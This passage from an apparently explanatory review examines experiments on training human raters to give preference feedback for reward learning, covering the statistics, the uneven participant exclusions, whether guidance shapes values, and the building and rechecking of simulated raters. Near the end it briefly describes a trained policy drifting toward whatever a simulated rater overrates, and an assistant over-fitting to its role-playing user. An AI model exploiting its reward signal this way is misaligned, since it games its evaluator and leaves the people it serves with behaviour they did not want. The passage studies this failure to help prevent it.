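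The evidence from the smaller experiments is also weaker than their significance tests suggest, because the tests treat every answer as independent even though each person gave about 50. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.1, 500 answers from ten people would carry about as much information as 85 independent ones. The 22-point rise from training in summed reward would still be significant, but the 7-point rise from training in regret and the 10-point rise from rewording the question would not.

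The team also removed many participants for misunderstanding the game or preferring a clip that ended in a crash with a sheep. In the rewording experiment, they removed 33 of 60. In the first training experiment, they removed 19 of 49, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, compared with 9 of 19 from each of the other two. Learning to calculate regret may have helped people understand the game, itself a benefit. But the uneven removals mean that the experiment compares nearly everyone in the regret group with only the more successful half or so of each other group.

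Answers from most of the guided groups also produced near-optimal policies more often than answers from the control groups did. The clearest exception was the group trained in summed reward within the same game. People in this group followed the rule, but the learned policies were poor, partly because few of the randomly chosen pairs included a clip that finished early. Knox and colleagues had found that the learner needs such pairs to infer whether moving is good or bad. The policies improved when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 such pairs with scripted answers. Training people to fit the model therefore helps only if the model can recover the goal from the questions they answer.

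### Does guidance measure preferences or shape them?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express a goal without changing the goal itself. That is possible in principle. When a doctor asks for a pain score from 0 to 10, explaining what the numbers mean makes the answers easier to interpret and needn't change how much the patient hurts. Likewise, if a rater and a learner agree that "better" means "more points so far", the learner will draw the right conclusion even if the rater favours a van driving the wrong way.

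Participants trained in summed reward rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, while those trained in regret gave 6.3. The summed-reward group was therefore following a definition of "better" that it only partly accepted. Its answers are useful to a learner built to use that definition, but would mislead anyone who reused the data as a record of what people prefer.

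The experiment can't show whether guidance changes people's own values, because the experimenters assigned the goal and scored the results against it. One way to test this would be to give two groups different goals, such as coins worth 1 point or 10, but the same training in how to answer. The training would have preserved the difference if the rewards learned from the groups' answers reflected it, but if those rewards were nearly the same, it would have replaced the groups' goals with a goal built into the training.

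The same test is harder to run when people bring their own goals. Practice examples can also teach raters what to value. Designers can reduce this risk by choosing examples with clear point values and leaving the real subject out of the training. People who never saw the training should then judge the finished policy.

### Rebuilding the simulator from human data

Researchers can also make the simulator more like the raters, rather than changing the raters, so that tests with it reveal problems earlier. They start with people's answers to questions for which the experimenters know the goal. They fit a model to some people's answers and check it on other people's. They then use the model as a scripted rater while developing the system, and finally recruit new people to test both the system and the simulator's predictions.

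A scripted rater could use the weights from the best-fitting model in Knox and colleagues' delivery study, which gave the van's final position almost as much weight as the points it earned. This would work with any reward function from which a program can calculate the value of a position. In the example of the van that detours for a coin, the usual scripted rater scores the detour 1 point higher than driving towards the destination, while one with these weights scores it 4.6 points lower.

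When behaviour is too complex to describe with a few weights, researchers can imitate it directly, as Hong and colleagues did with 10 Lunar Lander players. Their imitator reproduced the players' failure to allow for gravity without anyone having to program it. But an imitator trained on 10 people's pooled data can behave like none of them. If some players drift too far left and others too far right, it may switch between the two from one moment to the next. Hong and colleagues also treated the imitator as the true person in their analysis and didn't check the results with new players.

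A rebuilt simulator can become inaccurate when the policy changes. Suppose researchers fit one to early clips of a robot that keeps falling over. The rule "upright is better" may predict nearly all of people's choices. Once the robot stays upright in every clip, people start to compare how smoothly it walks, which the simulator hasn't learned to do. Training can make this worse, because a policy rewarded by the simulator will drift towards whatever the simulator overrates, much as Suh and colleagues' assistant became too well suited to its role-playing user.

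A human model can also fail when the task changes. A model that imitates Lunar Lander players has learned which buttons people press, but not why. If the game had weaker gravity, real players might crash less often, while the imitator would keep pressing the buttons that suited the old game. A model that separates goals from biases is more likely to adapt, provided that the bias stays the same. But the bias may change between tasks, since the control group's agreement with summed reward was 60.0% in the spaceship experiment and 53.7% in the delivery game.

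The population can change too, sometimes before the system reaches any users. A simulator built from the rewording experiment would represent the 27 people who passed the checks and none of the 33 who failed them. It might model careful raters well, but a company that collects feedback from all its users would also hear from people like the other 33. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may also ask for different things than a first-time participant.

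Rechecking a simulator can take much less work than rebuilding it. If it originally predicted 75% of people's choices, about 70 independent new answers are enough to detect a fall to 60% with 80% power. Those answers should come from current users judging the current policy's behaviour, because old clips would miss the changes most likely to matter. For language models, the check also has to cover whole conversations, since a simulator can predict single choices well and still be wrong about when people give up.
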